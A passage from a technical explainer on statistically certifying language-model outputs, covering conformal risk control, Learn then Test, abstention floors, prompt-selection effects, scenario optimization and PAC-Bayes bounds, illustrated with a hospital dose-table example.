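where Lᵢ is the loss on calibration note i at that threshold. With 100 notes and ε = 10%, the losses may add up to 9.1. If every loss is 0 or 1, that allows nine misses, which leads back to the 91st score.

The extra 1 is the largest loss the new note could have, since the hospital doesn't know its actual loss. Suppose an oracle did know that loss and chose the strictest threshold at which the average loss over all 101 notes was at most ε. By exchangeability, the new note's expected loss at the oracle's threshold is at most ε. Because the hospital assumes a loss of 1 for the new note, its threshold is at least as lenient as the oracle's. A more lenient threshold keeps more drugs, which cannot increase the share missing, so the expected loss at the hospital's threshold is also at most ε.

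The last step requires a *monotone* loss, meaning one that never rises as the rule becomes more cautious. The error rate among answered notes is not monotone. If a model's only wrong answer among ten notes is its most confident one, its error rate is 10% when it answers all ten and 100% when it answers only that one. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) points out that conformal risk control therefore doesn't directly apply to the conditional limit P( H = 1 | A = 1 ) ≤ ε. Conformal risk control does apply to the weaker limit on "violation and answered", because answering fewer notes can't increase the number of wrong answers.

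### Limiting the loss with stated confidence

A hospital that calibrates once and uses the result for a year may want a guarantee for its own threshold, with a stated δ. For the diagnosis codes, it can get one by raising the threshold from the 91st score to the 96th. Coverage then falls below 90% for only 2.4% of calibration sets and averages 95%, but the lists are longer.

*Risk-controlling prediction sets* do this for any bounded monotone loss. The hospital starts with the most cautious threshold and computes an upper confidence bound on the expected loss, for example with Hoeffding's inequality. It moves to stricter thresholds while the bound stays at or below ε, and keeps the last one that passed. It can use the full δ for each bound, despite testing many thresholds, because the true expected loss never falls as the threshold gets stricter. The hospital can therefore choose a threshold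 whose expected loss exceeds ε only if the bound is wrong where the true expected loss crosses ε.

*Learn then Test* does not need a monotone loss, so it can handle the error rate among answered notes. It treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis, "the violation rate here is above ε", and certifies the threshold only if the calibration data reject that hypothesis. With K candidates, the hospital can test each at level δ/K, by the union bound, or it can fix an order before seeing the calibration data, test each candidate at the full δ, and stop at the first failure. Balaji gives a short proof for this second, *fixed-sequence* version. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if it first certifies the earliest bad one in the order, and the probability of that is at most δ because that threshold is tested at level δ.

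| Method | Promise | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Split conformal prediction | The list misses the right answer with probability at most ε, averaged over calibration sets | Exchangeable data |
| Conformal risk control | The expected loss is at most ε, averaged over calibration sets | Exchangeable data, bounded monotone loss |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets | With probability 1 − δ, the calibration set yields a rule with expected loss at most ε | i.i.d. data, bounded monotone loss |
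| Learn then Test | The same | i.i.d. data, candidates (and any order of testing) fixed beforehand |

Only the last two methods produce a certificate in the sense used so far, but a method's name doesn't always show which kind of guarantee it gives. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, use "conformal risk control" for a bound on the average. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses it for a fixed-sequence procedure whose guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ. A δ in the theorem usually indicates the second kind of guarantee.

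A guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets is reasonable for a company that calibrates the same product separately for hundreds of hospitals, because shortfalls at some will balance surpluses at others. A single hospital has only one calibration set, so nothing offsets a shortfall there.

### Sets of sampled answers

Free text has no fixed list of answers to choose from, such as a list of 50 codes. One remedy is to let the model write several answers and treat them as the list. *Conformal Language Modeling*, by Quach and colleagues (2024), did this with Learn then Test. But for some questions, a model may never produce a right answer, however many answers it writes.

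*SAFER*, from October 2025, deals with this in two stages. The first finds the smallest number of samples s for which the Clopper–Pearson bound on the probability that all s answers are wrong is at most ε₁. If the maximum allowed number of samples doesn't achieve that, the procedure stops and reports the target as unreachable. Trying several values of s needs no correction, because an extra answer can't remove a right one from the set. The second stage drops answers whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Conformal risk control sets the threshold so that, if the set contains a right answer, the filter removes every right answer with probability at most ε₂. The combined limit on the probability of ending with no right answer is ε₁ + ε₂ − ε₁ε₂.

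The experiments used three question-answering datasets and five open models, with half the data for calibration and δ = 5%. An answer counted as right if its automatic sentence-similarity score against the reference was at least 0.6. On TriviaQA, with ε₁ = 5% and ε₂ = 10%, the combined limit is 14.5%. The sets from Llama-3.1-8B contained no right answer 13.2% of the time, and the rates for the other four models were between 12.5% and 13.8%. Filtering at this ε₂ cut the Llama model's average set from 7.9 answers to 5.5. An older method, TRON, assumes that every question eventually gets a right answer. With OpenChat-3.5 and a target of 3%, it missed more than 6% of the time.

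*SAFER* claims that the combined limit holds with probability 1 − δ. This doesn't follow from the two stages, because only the first stage's bound holds with that probability. The second stage bounds an average, so, as with the diagnosis codes, nearly half of all calibration sets will give a filter that loses right answers more often than ε₂. Slack in the first stage can make up for some of this. The reported averages support a guarantee about the average, but some individual splits probably went over 14.5%. The Llama model's 13.2% has a spread of ±1.6 points, although part of that spread is noise from the finite test set.

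Sets that average 5.5 answers are also of limited use to someone who needs only one answer. A librarian could quickly check five candidate titles, but a nurse who receives five different doses learns mainly that the model is uncertain.

### Removing unsupported claims

A long answer usually mixes true and false claims, and a system can delete the doubtful ones. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) turned this into a conformal method that gives each claim a confidence score. For each calibration answer, the hospital records the highest score of any false claim, or zero if every claim is true. With 100 answers and a 90% target, the threshold is the 91st smallest of these recorded scores, and the system keeps only claims that score above it. By the ranking argument, a new answer keeps a false claim at most 10/101 of the time. Deleting more claims never adds a false one, so the loss is monotone. An answer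 with no claims left counts as true.

Deleting claims can ruin an answer whose parts depend on each other. If the filter removes the third step of a calculation, the conclusion no longer follows. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore accept or reject whole answers. They multiply the scores of all the claims and keep an answer only if the product reaches a threshold. Ten claims at 0.97 each give 0.74, so longer answers are less likely to pass at the same score per claim. The system draws 20 answers to each prompt and returns one of those that pass, chosen at random. It also gives abstention a fixed weight of 10% in the draw before filtering, so it always has a safe outcome when no answer passes.

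This loss is no longer monotone. Suppose two right answers and one wrong one pass the threshold, so a random choice among them is wrong a third of the time (ignoring abstention). A stricter threshold may remove one of the right answers, which raises the error rate to a half. The method fixes this by replacing the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. The new loss is monotone and never smaller than the original, so conformal risk control applies to it.

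They compared the two approaches on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems, over ten random splits with 50 test prompts each. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the answers, GPT-4o scored the claims and GPT-5.4 labelled them true or false. Without filtering, roughly 40% of the biographies and half of the mathematics answers were free of false claims. Both methods reached every higher target tested. In mathematics, deletion very often left solutions incomplete once the target was 60% or more. Among the answers that whole-answer selection returned, the share of complete solutions rose as the target got stricter.

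For the biographies, by contrast, a model acting as judge preferred the heavily edited text to a refusal when abstentions were counted. This is plausible because five true sentences of a biography are useful on their own. When the system did answer, the new method's answers were also slightly less likely to be entirely true. This is consistent with the guarantee, which counts every abstention as a success. It therefore limits the probability that the system gives a false answer, but not the error rate among the answers it returns.

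### Answering or abstaining

For a dose table, the hospital wants one entry or none, and a limit on the error rate among the entries that staff see. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, limit this rate. Their system draws ten answers, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. It answers when the spread is below a threshold. They use the highest threshold for which an upper bound on the error rate among accepted calibration answers is at most ε.

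They tested seven open models on TriviaQA over 100 random splits. At ε = 10% with Clopper–Pearson bounds, the error rates among accepted answers averaged between 8.6% and 9.2%. The share of questions answered ranged from 52% for Qwen2.5-3B to 99.9% for Qwen2.5-14B. At ε = 5%, Hoeffding's bound gave no usable threshold in any of the 100 splits for six of the seven models, while Clopper–Pearson gave one in every split for four models.

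The theorem doesn't cover the algorithm as printed. The theorem divides δ among thresholds fixed in advance, while the algorithm tries every calibration score as a threshold, tests each at the full δ, and keeps the last that passes. Dong and Shinnou call this fixed-sequence testing, but the algorithm doesn't stop at the first failure, as that method requires. If the uncertainty score carried no information, testing the thresholds in turn would be equivalent to recomputing a fixed-sample bound after each answer in a random sequence. In the earlier example with 40 answers, that raised the chance of a false certificate from 5% to 14%. The average error rates suggest that the mismatch does little harm with these scores.

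### How much a system must leave unanswered

Some targets force a system to abstain often, whatever method sets the threshold. Let μ be the *base violation rate*, the rate when the model answers everything, and let p be the share of inputs it answers under the rule. The violations on answered inputs make up at most εp of all inputs if the rule meets its limit. The unanswered inputs make up 1 − p, and at worst the model would have got all of them wrong. So

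μ ≤ εp + (1 − p),

and rearranging gives the *abstention floor*:

share unanswered ≥ (μ − ε) / (1 − ε).

Kotte uses this to check whether a target is practical before calibrating. A 72-billion-parameter model had μ = 24% on a task of extracting names from news text. For ε = 10%, the floor on abstention is 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%. Out of 1,000 inputs, the model would get 240 wrong. If a perfect score picked out 156 of those for abstention, 84 wrong answers would remain among 844, just under 10%. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, with μ = 42%, would have to leave at least 35.6% unanswered. Under the weaker limit on "violation and answered", the floor is μ − ε, or 14% for the larger model.

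Only a score that ranks every wrong answer below every right one reaches the floor. If the score is unrelated to correctness, as in Mohandas's example of a model that is equally confident in right and wrong answers, the system can meet the limit only by answering nothing. Comparing the floor with Dong and Shinnou's results shows where real scores fall between these extremes. Their second dataset, CommonsenseQA, contains multiple-choice questions.

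| Model and dataset (ε = 10%) | Base violation rate | Floor | Actually unanswered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 11.5% | 1.7% | 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, TriviaQA | 16.3% | 7.0% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 27.1% | 19.0% | 39.2% |
| Vicuna-13B, CommonsenseQA | 34.7% | 27.4% | 86.8% |

The second row has a floor of 7%, yet the system left almost half the questions unanswered. Statistical margin explains a little of this, since the error rate among accepted answers was 8.6%, below the permitted 10%. Interpolating between the results for ε = 10% and ε = 15% suggests that the system would still have skipped about 39% without the margin. The rest of the gap comes from confident wrong answers, which require a threshold so high that it also excludes many right ones.

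The floor takes the model's answers as given. A better model or prompt lowers μ and moves the floor with it.

### Small calibration sets

Expert labels are expensive, so a hospital may have only a hundred. In October 2026, Balaji studied what certificates can achieve with about that many labels. Seven open models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters solved school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. Balaji scored each solution using signals such as token probabilities or a *probe* (a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations). The calibration sets had 67 to 158 problems, and δ was 10%.

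The zero-failure rule explains most of the outcome. With one threshold fixed in advance, certifying ε = 10% takes 22 accepted solutions without an error. With 20 candidate thresholds and δ divided among them, it takes 51. Certifying ε = 5% with the same 20 thresholds takes 104, and four of the seven calibration sets were each smaller than that. These counts include only accepted solutions, so a system that accepts half of the solutions needs twice as many labels. They also assume no errors. If 5% of the accepted solutions are wrong, certifying 10% takes about 195.

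Harder tasks have higher base violation rates, so Balaji set each model's target relative to its base rate. At a target of three quarters of the base rate, the standard certificate covered 5% of the solutions on average. For 15 of the 21 combinations of model and signal, it produced a threshold in at most 10% of the random splits.

The fixed-sequence version avoids dividing δ, but it fails in the obvious order, which starts with the strictest threshold. Only a handful of calibration solutions lie above that threshold, too few to pass the test even if none has errors, so the procedure stops at the first test. Balaji sets the thresholds from training data and starts at one expected to accept a few times the minimum number of solutions needed to pass. This raised average coverage from 5% to 16% and the share of splits in which the procedure issued a threshold from 10% to 28%. The gains were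 largest with fewer than a few hundred problems.

#### When a certificate rarely appears

A low δ does not ensure that most issued certificates are true, as the example of 10,000 submitted prompts showed. The problem is worst for a procedure that usually abstains. If a procedure issues a threshold with probability P, the probability that an issued threshold is bad can be as high as δ/P. When P is at or below δ, every issued threshold could be bad.

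Balaji simulated cases in which the true error rate was known. In one, with 78 calibration problems and a target of half the base rate, the standard procedure produced a threshold in 0.4% of draws, and 69% of those thresholds had a true error rate above the target. It therefore failed in fewer than 0.3% of all draws, far below the permitted 10%. Failing thresholds usually exceeded the target by a small amount. In seven of the eight simulated settings, the median failing threshold had a true error rate 4% to 12% above the target in relative terms, so with a target of 10%, the true error rate would be about 11%.

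Dong and Shinnou's results may include a real example. For Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA at ε = 5%, only 14 of the 100 splits produced a threshold, and the error rate among accepted answers in those 14 averaged 5.5%. A hospital that keeps re-splitting its data until one split yields a certificate is selecting for these cases. Balaji recommends reporting how often the procedure issues a threshold alongside how many answers it accepts.

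#### Better scores or more labels

Across the seven models, coverage followed the quality of the score more closely than it followed the model's accuracy. The usual measure of a score's quality is the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The probe covered about 1.8 times as many solutions as token probabilities did when the target equalled the base rate, and about three times as many at the stricter target. The probe requires access to the model's weights, which a hospital using a commercial service won't have.

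In simulations with a base violation rate of 16% and a target of 12%, a score with an AUC of 0.76 needs about 200 labeled problems to yield a threshold in most draws and about 500 to cover half the solutions. A score with an AUC of 0.66 covers fewer than half even with 3,000 problems. A hospital with a weak score should therefore improve it before paying for thousands of labels.

The threshold's guarantee also holds only for answers produced in the same way as the calibration answers. An operator might draw 32 solutions and show the one with the highest score, which favours wrong solutions that happen to score well. For the probe on Qwen3-4B, this raised the error rate among accepted solutions from 0.87 to 1.52 times the target. Calibrating on solutions selected by the same rule restores the guarantee, but in three of the four main cases the system then answered at most 0.5% of the time.

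### Kotte's 716 attempts

Kotte tried to certify a much wider range of tasks in June 2026. The paper covers six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and eight datasets for extracting names, answering questions, choosing among options and filling in structured records. There were 716 configurations in all, using up to six confidence scores and four targets of up to 20%. For each configuration, the procedure looked for a threshold that kept the expected loss among answered inputs at or below the target ε, with δ = 10%.

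| Bound | Certified out of 716 | Failures on test data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hoeffding | 51 (7.1%) | 0 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 72 (10.1%) | 0 |
| Betting | 80 (11.2%) | 0 |

Over five random splits of the data, each of the three bounds had only one certificate fail on the test data, out of 261, 361 and 409 respectively. A δ of 10% would have allowed far more failures, so these bounds are conservative. Most of the successes came from easy cases. Of the 80 betting certificates, 72 came from the 88 configurations in which the loss varied least, and eight came from the other 628. Filling in records, where the average loss was 3.3%, needed no abstention.

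Kotte attributes the failures mainly to the base violation rates, which reached 80% on one set of questions. At ε = 10%, the floors on abstention averaged 40% for extracting names, 58% for answering questions and 36% for choosing among options. But a floor of 58% does not by itself prevent a certificate, because the system may abstain that often or more. For certification to fail, the scores must also be too weak to isolate a group of mostly right answers, and many were. On every task except filling in records, scores based on token probabilities had average AUCs between 0.49 and 0.62. Agreement among repeated answers did better, at 0.60 to 0.82.

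The search procedure may also have caused some failures. It starts at the strictest threshold that accepts at least 20 calibration examples and stops at the first failure. With 20 examples, none of the three bounds can pass at any of the four targets, even without errors. At ε = 10%, the Hoeffding, Bernstein and betting tests need at least 150, 71 and 49 error-free examples, respectively. A score with many distinct values can therefore fail at the first step even though a more permissive threshold would have passed. Balaji's later starting point avoids this problem. A score with few distinct values, such as agreement among ten answers, is less affected because its top value already covers many examples.

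Relaxing the target allows more combinations of model, dataset and score to be certified, and it also changes which bound does best. Out of 179 combinations, Hoeffding certified 42 at ε = 30%, betting 41 and Bernstein 35. At 40% the numbers were 57, 55 and 48. With 100 accepted answers and δ = 10%, Hoeffding's margin is 12.2 percentage points whatever the error rate, while Bernstein's is 10.5 points if 2% of the answers are wrong and 15.8 points if 15% are. Bernstein does better under a strict target because only samples with few errors can meet it. A relaxed target also admits samples with many errors, for which Hoeffding's margin is smaller. Kotte calculates that at δ = 10% this reversal cannot occur for targets below 16.9%.

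Kotte's paper is a single-author preprint, and the 11% success rate describes models of at most 72 billion parameters with these particular scores. A stronger model would have lower base rates and could pass far more often. The floor follows from simple algebra and applies to any model, but it has to be recomputed for new inputs. When Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another, most no longer met their limits.

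For yes-or-no violations, Clopper–Pearson remains the better choice. Balaji found that neither a betting bound nor a refinement of Hoeffding's covered more than it did in any of the 21 combinations. The choice among Kotte's three bounds matters for graded losses, such as the share of names a model missed, and in that case the hospital should make that choice before looking at the calibration results.

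## Choosing a prompt or configuration without invalidating the guarantee

The certificates described so far apply to a system that the hospital fixed before the test. In practice, the hospital will try several versions and keep the one that does best. If it uses the same notes to choose that version and to certify it, the probability that the certificate is false can be far greater than δ.

### Twenty prompts, one set of notes

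Suppose the hospital writes 20 versions of the instruction for its dose table, tests each on the same 299 notes, and adopts one that made no errors. Suppose also that all 20 have a violation rate just above 1%. Each then has about a 5% chance of making no errors on the 299 notes. If the versions' errors are independent, the chance that at least one version makes none is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This is also the chance that the hospital certifies a prompt whose violation rate is above 1%.

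The chance is lower when the versions make the same errors. If all 20 fail on exactly the same notes, they pass or fail together, and the chance stays at 5%. Prompts for the same model probably share many failures, so the true chance is somewhere in between, but the hospital doesn't know where.

The winner's score is misleading too. If all 20 versions have a true violation rate of 3% and make errors independently, then in a test on 300 notes the best one will have four or fewer violations (an observed rate of 1.3% or less) about two thirds of the time. The ordinary 95% upper bound for the winner will be below 3% in 33% of such tests.

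### Splitting δ or using fresh notes

One way to restore the guarantee is to divide δ equally among the 20 candidates, as Learn then Test can do for thresholds. Each test then has an error probability of 0.05/20 = 0.25%, and the zero-failure rule requires 597 failure-free answers per prompt instead of 299.

The other solution is to choose the prompt on one sample and certify it on another. The hospital can choose the prompt by any method, provided it then tests only that prompt on 299 notes that were not used to choose it. The prompt counts as a fixed system in that test because the choice did not depend on those notes.

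| | Split δ over 20 prompts | Choose on 300 notes, certify on 299 new ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notes needed | 597 | 599 |
| Answers to check | 11,940 | 6,299 |
| Chance that a prompt with a 0.1% violation rate passes | 55% | 74%, if the hospital chose it |
| Prompts certified | Every one that passes | Only the winner |

The two repairs need almost the same number of notes. They also take about the same amount of work if a pharmacist writes down the correct dose for each note once and a program compares the entries, but using fresh notes takes much less work if the pharmacist has to read every answer.

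The hospital could save more by choosing on 100 notes, but it may not find the best prompt with so few. Suppose one prompt has a violation rate of 0.1% and the other 19 have a rate of 1%. On 100 notes, about seven of the 19 will show no violations, so the best prompt will usually be tied with several worse ones. On 300 notes, only about one of the 19 will show none. If the worse prompts had a 5% violation rate, 100 notes would be enough.

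The hospital also has no certified prompt if the winner fails on the fresh notes, and it can't then test the runner-up on those notes at the full δ. If it wants a fallback, it should decide beforehand to test the best two prompts at δ/2 each. Each prompt then needs 368 clean answers to pass.

A test on fresh notes is valid whether the vendor has already tried 20 prompts or 20,000, along with different temperatures and model versions. This is useful to a buyer because the vendor may not have kept count. However, the same notes can't be used for a second test after the prompt has been revised in response to the first. Suppose the prompt fails on one of the 299 notes, and the vendor adds a sentence to the prompt that fixes that failure. The revised prompt may well pass on the same 299 notes, but the result wouldn't be valid because the vendor used those notes to revise the prompt.

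#### When each prompt depends on the last result

Splitting δ is practical even when the fixed list of candidates is long, because the number of clean answers required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A list of 1,000 prompts requires 986 clean answers. A list of every possible 20-token prompt, with a vocabulary of 50,000, requires about 21,800.

However, the hospital has to count every prompt it might have tried, which can be far more than the number it did try. Suppose the team starts with a plain instruction, finds a note the model gets wrong, and adds that note to the prompt as a worked example with the right dose. After five rounds, the prompt contains five examples, and the model gets all the other notes right. The team has tried only six prompts, but dividing δ by six is not enough, because different notes would have led to different prompts.

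The correct count is the number of ways to choose five notes out of n. (The order of the examples should follow some fixed rule.) Each choice determines a prompt, and the other n − 5 notes test it, so the hospital needs

C(n, 5) × (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻⁵ ≤ δ.

At ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this takes about 3,950 notes. The hospital would do better to build the prompt on a few hundred notes and certify it on 299 new ones.

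### Prompt Risk Control

Zollo and colleagues combined selection and certification in Prompt Risk Control, which they presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. The user supplies a list of candidate prompts, a loss function, a measure of risk such as the mean or a percentile, and a limit on that risk. The procedure then works as follows:

1. The model answers every validation query with every candidate prompt, and the loss function scores the answers.
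2. For each prompt, the procedure computes an upper bound on the risk, corrected for the number of tests.
3. It returns all prompts whose bound is below the limit. If there are none, the user has to improve the model or relax the limit.
4. The user picks one of the returned prompts, for example the one with the most helpful answers.

The user can choose the final prompt with the same data used in the earlier steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prompt on the returned list meets the limit, so the guarantee holds whichever one the user picks and for whatever reason. A test of the selected prompt on fresh notes would certify only that prompt, not the others on the list.

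The number of candidates grows quickly. In one of the paper's examples, combining five instructions with five sample conversations gives 25 prompts. Each pair of a prompt and a loss function counts as a separate test, so a hospital that checks 20 prompts for both wrong doses and wrong units has 40 tests and needs 666 clean answers, instead of the 597 needed for 20 tests. For percentiles, the procedure bounds the whole distribution of losses at once, so the user can read off any number of percentiles, or the CVaR, without a further correction.

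The main experiment used 20 prompts for Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, and 3,500 queries. Separate programs scored each reply for toxicity and helpfulness. The limit on toxicity was 0.05 at the 92.5th percentile, with δ = 5%, so up to 7.5% of replies could score above 0.05. On held-out test data, the prompt with the most helpful replies exceeded this limit, while the most helpful of the certified prompts stayed within it. When asked how to sabotage a roller coaster, the model given the first prompt suggested a bomb, and the model given the second refused. The prompts differed only slightly, and it would have been hard to guess from the wording which was safer. The first told the chatbot to give accurate information, share wisdom and be friendly, and the second told it to spread positivity, share knowledge and be kind.

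With 3,500 queries, correcting for 20 prompts makes the test only slightly stricter. If the user wanted only this one percentile and used the exact binomial test, a single prompt could pass with up to about 6.7% of its replies over the limit. Splitting δ equally among the 20 prompts lowers this maximum by about half a percentage point.

In another experiment, Falcon 40B summarised patients' medical questions. The limit applied to the Gini coefficient of the losses, which measures how unevenly errors fall across patients. The prompt with the best average summaries did not meet the limit, so the user had to give up some average quality to spread errors more evenly.

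A third experiment bounded the error rate of a single prompt for writing code, using 500 problems in each of 100 trials. Zollo and colleagues say such a bound comes "for free" when a developer has already chosen and benchmarked a prompt on a validation set. That is right if the developer used the set only to measure the prompt, but if they also used it to choose among 20 prompts, the bound needs the correction for 20.

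These models are several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the procedure treats the model as a black box and works for any newer one. Later papers by Kotte and Balaji apply the same idea to confidence thresholds instead of prompts, and use fixed-sequence tests instead of splitting δ equally. Such a sequence is easy to set up for thresholds because they have a natural order, but the hospital would first have to rank its prompts on separate data.

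### The scenario approach

Splitting δ equally requires a finite list of candidates, so it doesn't work for a weight that can take any value between 0 and 1. The scenario approach, used to set the oil depot's stock from past records, can handle such choices when the problem has a suitable structure. *Uncertain Convex Programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) gave an early bound on how often the approach's solutions violate the requirement in new cases.

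Suppose the hospital's system produces nine warning signals for each dose, such as the model's own uncertainty, the disagreement between repeated answers and the poor legibility of the scan. The hospital wants to combine them into an error allowance,

allowance = b + w₁ × signal 1 + … + w₉ × signal 9,

and send doses with a large allowance to a pharmacist. It wants the allowances to be small on average, but the actual error should exceed the allowance on at most 1% of notes. This is a chance constraint on ten numbers, b and the nine weights. The scenario approach replaces it with n ordinary constraints, one for each labelled note:

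minimise the average allowance subject to errorᵢ ≤ allowanceᵢ for i = 1, …, n.

The average can come from a separate batch of notes, which need no labels. An ordinary computer can solve this problem quickly because every constraint is linear in the ten numbers.

The solution fits all n notes, but they are the notes that produced it, so the zero-failure rule doesn't apply. Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved the bound that does. If V is the violation rate of the solution and d is the number of quantities to choose, then

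P( V > ε ) ≤ Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summing over i = 0, …, d − 1.

The theorem requires independent samples and either a unique solution or a fixed rule for breaking ties. It also requires the objective and every constraint to be convex in the decision. For a constraint, this means that if two settings satisfy it for a given note, every setting on the straight line between them does too.

The Clopper–Pearson bound uses the same sum for a test with d − 1 violations. Choosing d numbers therefore takes as many samples as certifying a fixed system while allowing d − 1 violations. At ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the hospital's ten numbers take 1,568. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* gives a simpler formula for a sufficient number of samples,

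n ≥ (2/ε) × ( ln(1/δ) + d ),

which gives about 2,600 for the hospital. That is two thirds more than necessary, but the formula needs no computer.

#### Why the number of variables matters

Campi and Garatti give the example of drawing 1,650 random points in a plane and finding the smallest circle that contains them all. With a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁵, the circle contains at least 99% of the population from which the points came, however that population is distributed. Choosing the circle means choosing three quantities, two for the centre and one for the radius.

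Two or three points on the edge determine the circle. Removing any other point would leave it unchanged, so the remaining 1,647 or more serve almost as a fresh test. Campi and Garatti call a sample whose removal changes the solution a *support constraint*, and a convex problem with d variables has at most d of them. The hospital's prompt with five worked examples has the same structure, since five notes determine the prompt and the rest test it.

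An earlier bound for convex problems was C(n, d) × (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵈ, which is the formula for the five examples with d in place of 5. For the circle it gives 48.4, which is useless as a bound on a probability. The 2008 theorem is exact for problems that always have d support constraints, so nobody can improve it without further assumptions. For d = 10, ε = 1% and δ = 10⁻⁵, the theorem reduces the number of samples required from 8,675 to 2,942.

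#### Why the theorem doesn't help with network weights

For a model with a billion weights, the simple formula requires about 2 × 10¹¹ samples at ε = 1%. A pharmacist checking one answer a minute would need almost two million years of full-time work to check them all. The exact theorem would only halve the number of samples.

Even with enough samples, the theorem wouldn't apply. A neural network's output is not a convex function of its weights, so there may be a bad set of weights halfway between two good ones. Without convexity, there can be as many as n support constraints. A large network can memorise its training examples, and removing any one of them may change the weights, in which case no examples are left to act as a test. The solution also isn't unique, since swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, gives different weights but identical outputs.

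The theorem is better suited to setting a few adjustable numbers around a finished model, such as thresholds, weights for combining signals, or weights for averaging numerical estimates from several models. In the last case, the requirement that the average be within some distance of the right value is convex in the weights. The hospital must fix the models and signals before it draws the n notes, because d does not count those choices.

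#### Discarding awkward samples

A single unusual note can make the solution worse. If a scanning error changes 5 mg to 500 mg and none of the warning signals detects it, every allowance may have to increase to cover that note. The hospital may prefer to discard a few such notes and solve the problem without them.

Discarding samples is another choice based on the data, so it requires more of them. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Eichelbeck and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound for r discarded samples. The sum above now runs to i = r + d − 1 and is multiplied by C(r + d − 1, r). If the hospital discards ten notes when choosing its ten numbers, the factor is 92,378, and the number of notes needed rises from 1,568 to about 5,000.

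The factor disappears for certain methods of discarding. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, use one that repeatedly solves the problem, removing all d support constraints each time. If the hospital's problem always has d support constraints, this method would need only about 2,780 notes. With a single variable, the factor is always 1.

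### A conformal threshold as a one-variable problem

With one variable, the scenario approach gives the same threshold as split conformal prediction. In the example with 50 diagnosis codes, the hospital sorted 100 scores and took the 91st as its threshold. It could have written this as

minimise q subject to scoreᵢ ≤ q for all but nine of the 100 notes.

The smallest such q is the 91st score. O'Sullivan and colleagues prove that the expected violation rate is at most (r + d)/(n + 1). Here r = 9 and d = 1, so the bound is 10/101, or 9.9%, which matches the result of the ranking argument.

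The full theorem also covers how much the true miss rate varies between calibration sets, and it gives the same probabilities as the beta distribution in the previous section.

This equivalence shows that the hospital needs more data if it calibrates more than one number. For example, d is 2 if it sets one threshold for the dose and another for the drug name on the same notes. However, the equivalence has not produced stronger guarantees. The follow-up paper *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) extends it to more general ways of discarding samples, and describes the value of that result as mainly interpretive.

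### Conformal predictive programming

*Conformal Predictive Programming for Chance Constrained Optimization* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) avoids the convexity condition by using two sets of samples. Its method first finds the decision with the lowest objective value among those that satisfy the requirement on a large enough share of the training samples. It then keeps that decision fixed and applies split conformal prediction to fresh calibration samples.

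For example, the hospital might want the cheapest of its 20 prompts for which errors above 50% occur on at most 5% of notes. It picks a prompt using the first sample, then measures that prompt's error on each of 200 new notes and takes the 191st smallest. If that error is 40%, the prompt meets the requirement. If it is 58%, the hospital can guarantee only that errors above 58% occur on at most 5% of notes. Either way, the 5% is an average over calibration sets, as in ordinary conformal prediction.

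The second stage does not depend on how the first stage found its answer, so the decision can be a prompt, a set of weights or the output of an unreliable search. The method is a version of choosing on one sample and certifying on another. Zhao and colleagues tested it on an investment portfolio, a robot that had to reach a target, and a small nonlinear problem, but not on a language model. On the nonlinear problem, with ε = 5% and 300 repetitions, the share of test samples that met the constraint was centred on 95%, and its spread narrowed as the training sample grew.

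The cheapest decision usually only just meets the requirement on the training sample, so it often fails on the calibration sample. Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing new training and calibration data until a decision passes, but this brings back the selection effect. Suppose every decision the search finds has a true violation rate of 7%. With 200 calibration notes, a decision passes if at most nine break the requirement, which happens 10% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is nearly two thirds. Zhao and colleagues also suggest requiring a safety margin in the first stage, which is the better remedy because it makes a good decision more likely without repeating the test.

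### Bounds that use the training data

With a billion weights, the hospital can neither list the candidates nor use the scenario theorem. Statisticians have other methods that can, in principle, bound a network's error from the same data that trained it. The simplest splits δ unequally. Before seeing the data, the hospital gives every possible system s a share P(s), with all the shares adding up to at most 1, and tests s at an error probability of δ × P(s). The union bound still holds, and the number of clean answers needed becomes

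n ≥ ( ln(1/P(s)) + ln(1/δ) ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

A *compression bound* sets the shares by file size. If a coding scheme fixed in advance can store a system in b bits, that system's share is 2⁻ᵇ. The shares add up to at most 1 if no valid file is the beginning of another. At ε = 1%, each bit raises the number of clean answers required by about 69. A model with a billion 16-bit weights would need about 10¹² clean answers. A small add-on to a fixed model, with 1,000 adjustable 8-bit numbers, would still need about 550,000. Compressing the file further reduces the number required, but the certificate then covers the compressed model, which the hospital would have to use instead of the original.

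A *PAC-Bayes bound* replaces the single system with a probability distribution Q over systems. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". For losses between 0 and 1, a standard version holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every Q at once:

average true loss ≤ average training loss + √( ( KL(Q, P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / (2n) ).

KL(Q, P) measures how much Q differs from P, the distribution the developer chose before training. The averages are over systems drawn from Q, so the bound applies to a model whose weights are picked at random from Q and may not hold for a particular set of weights.

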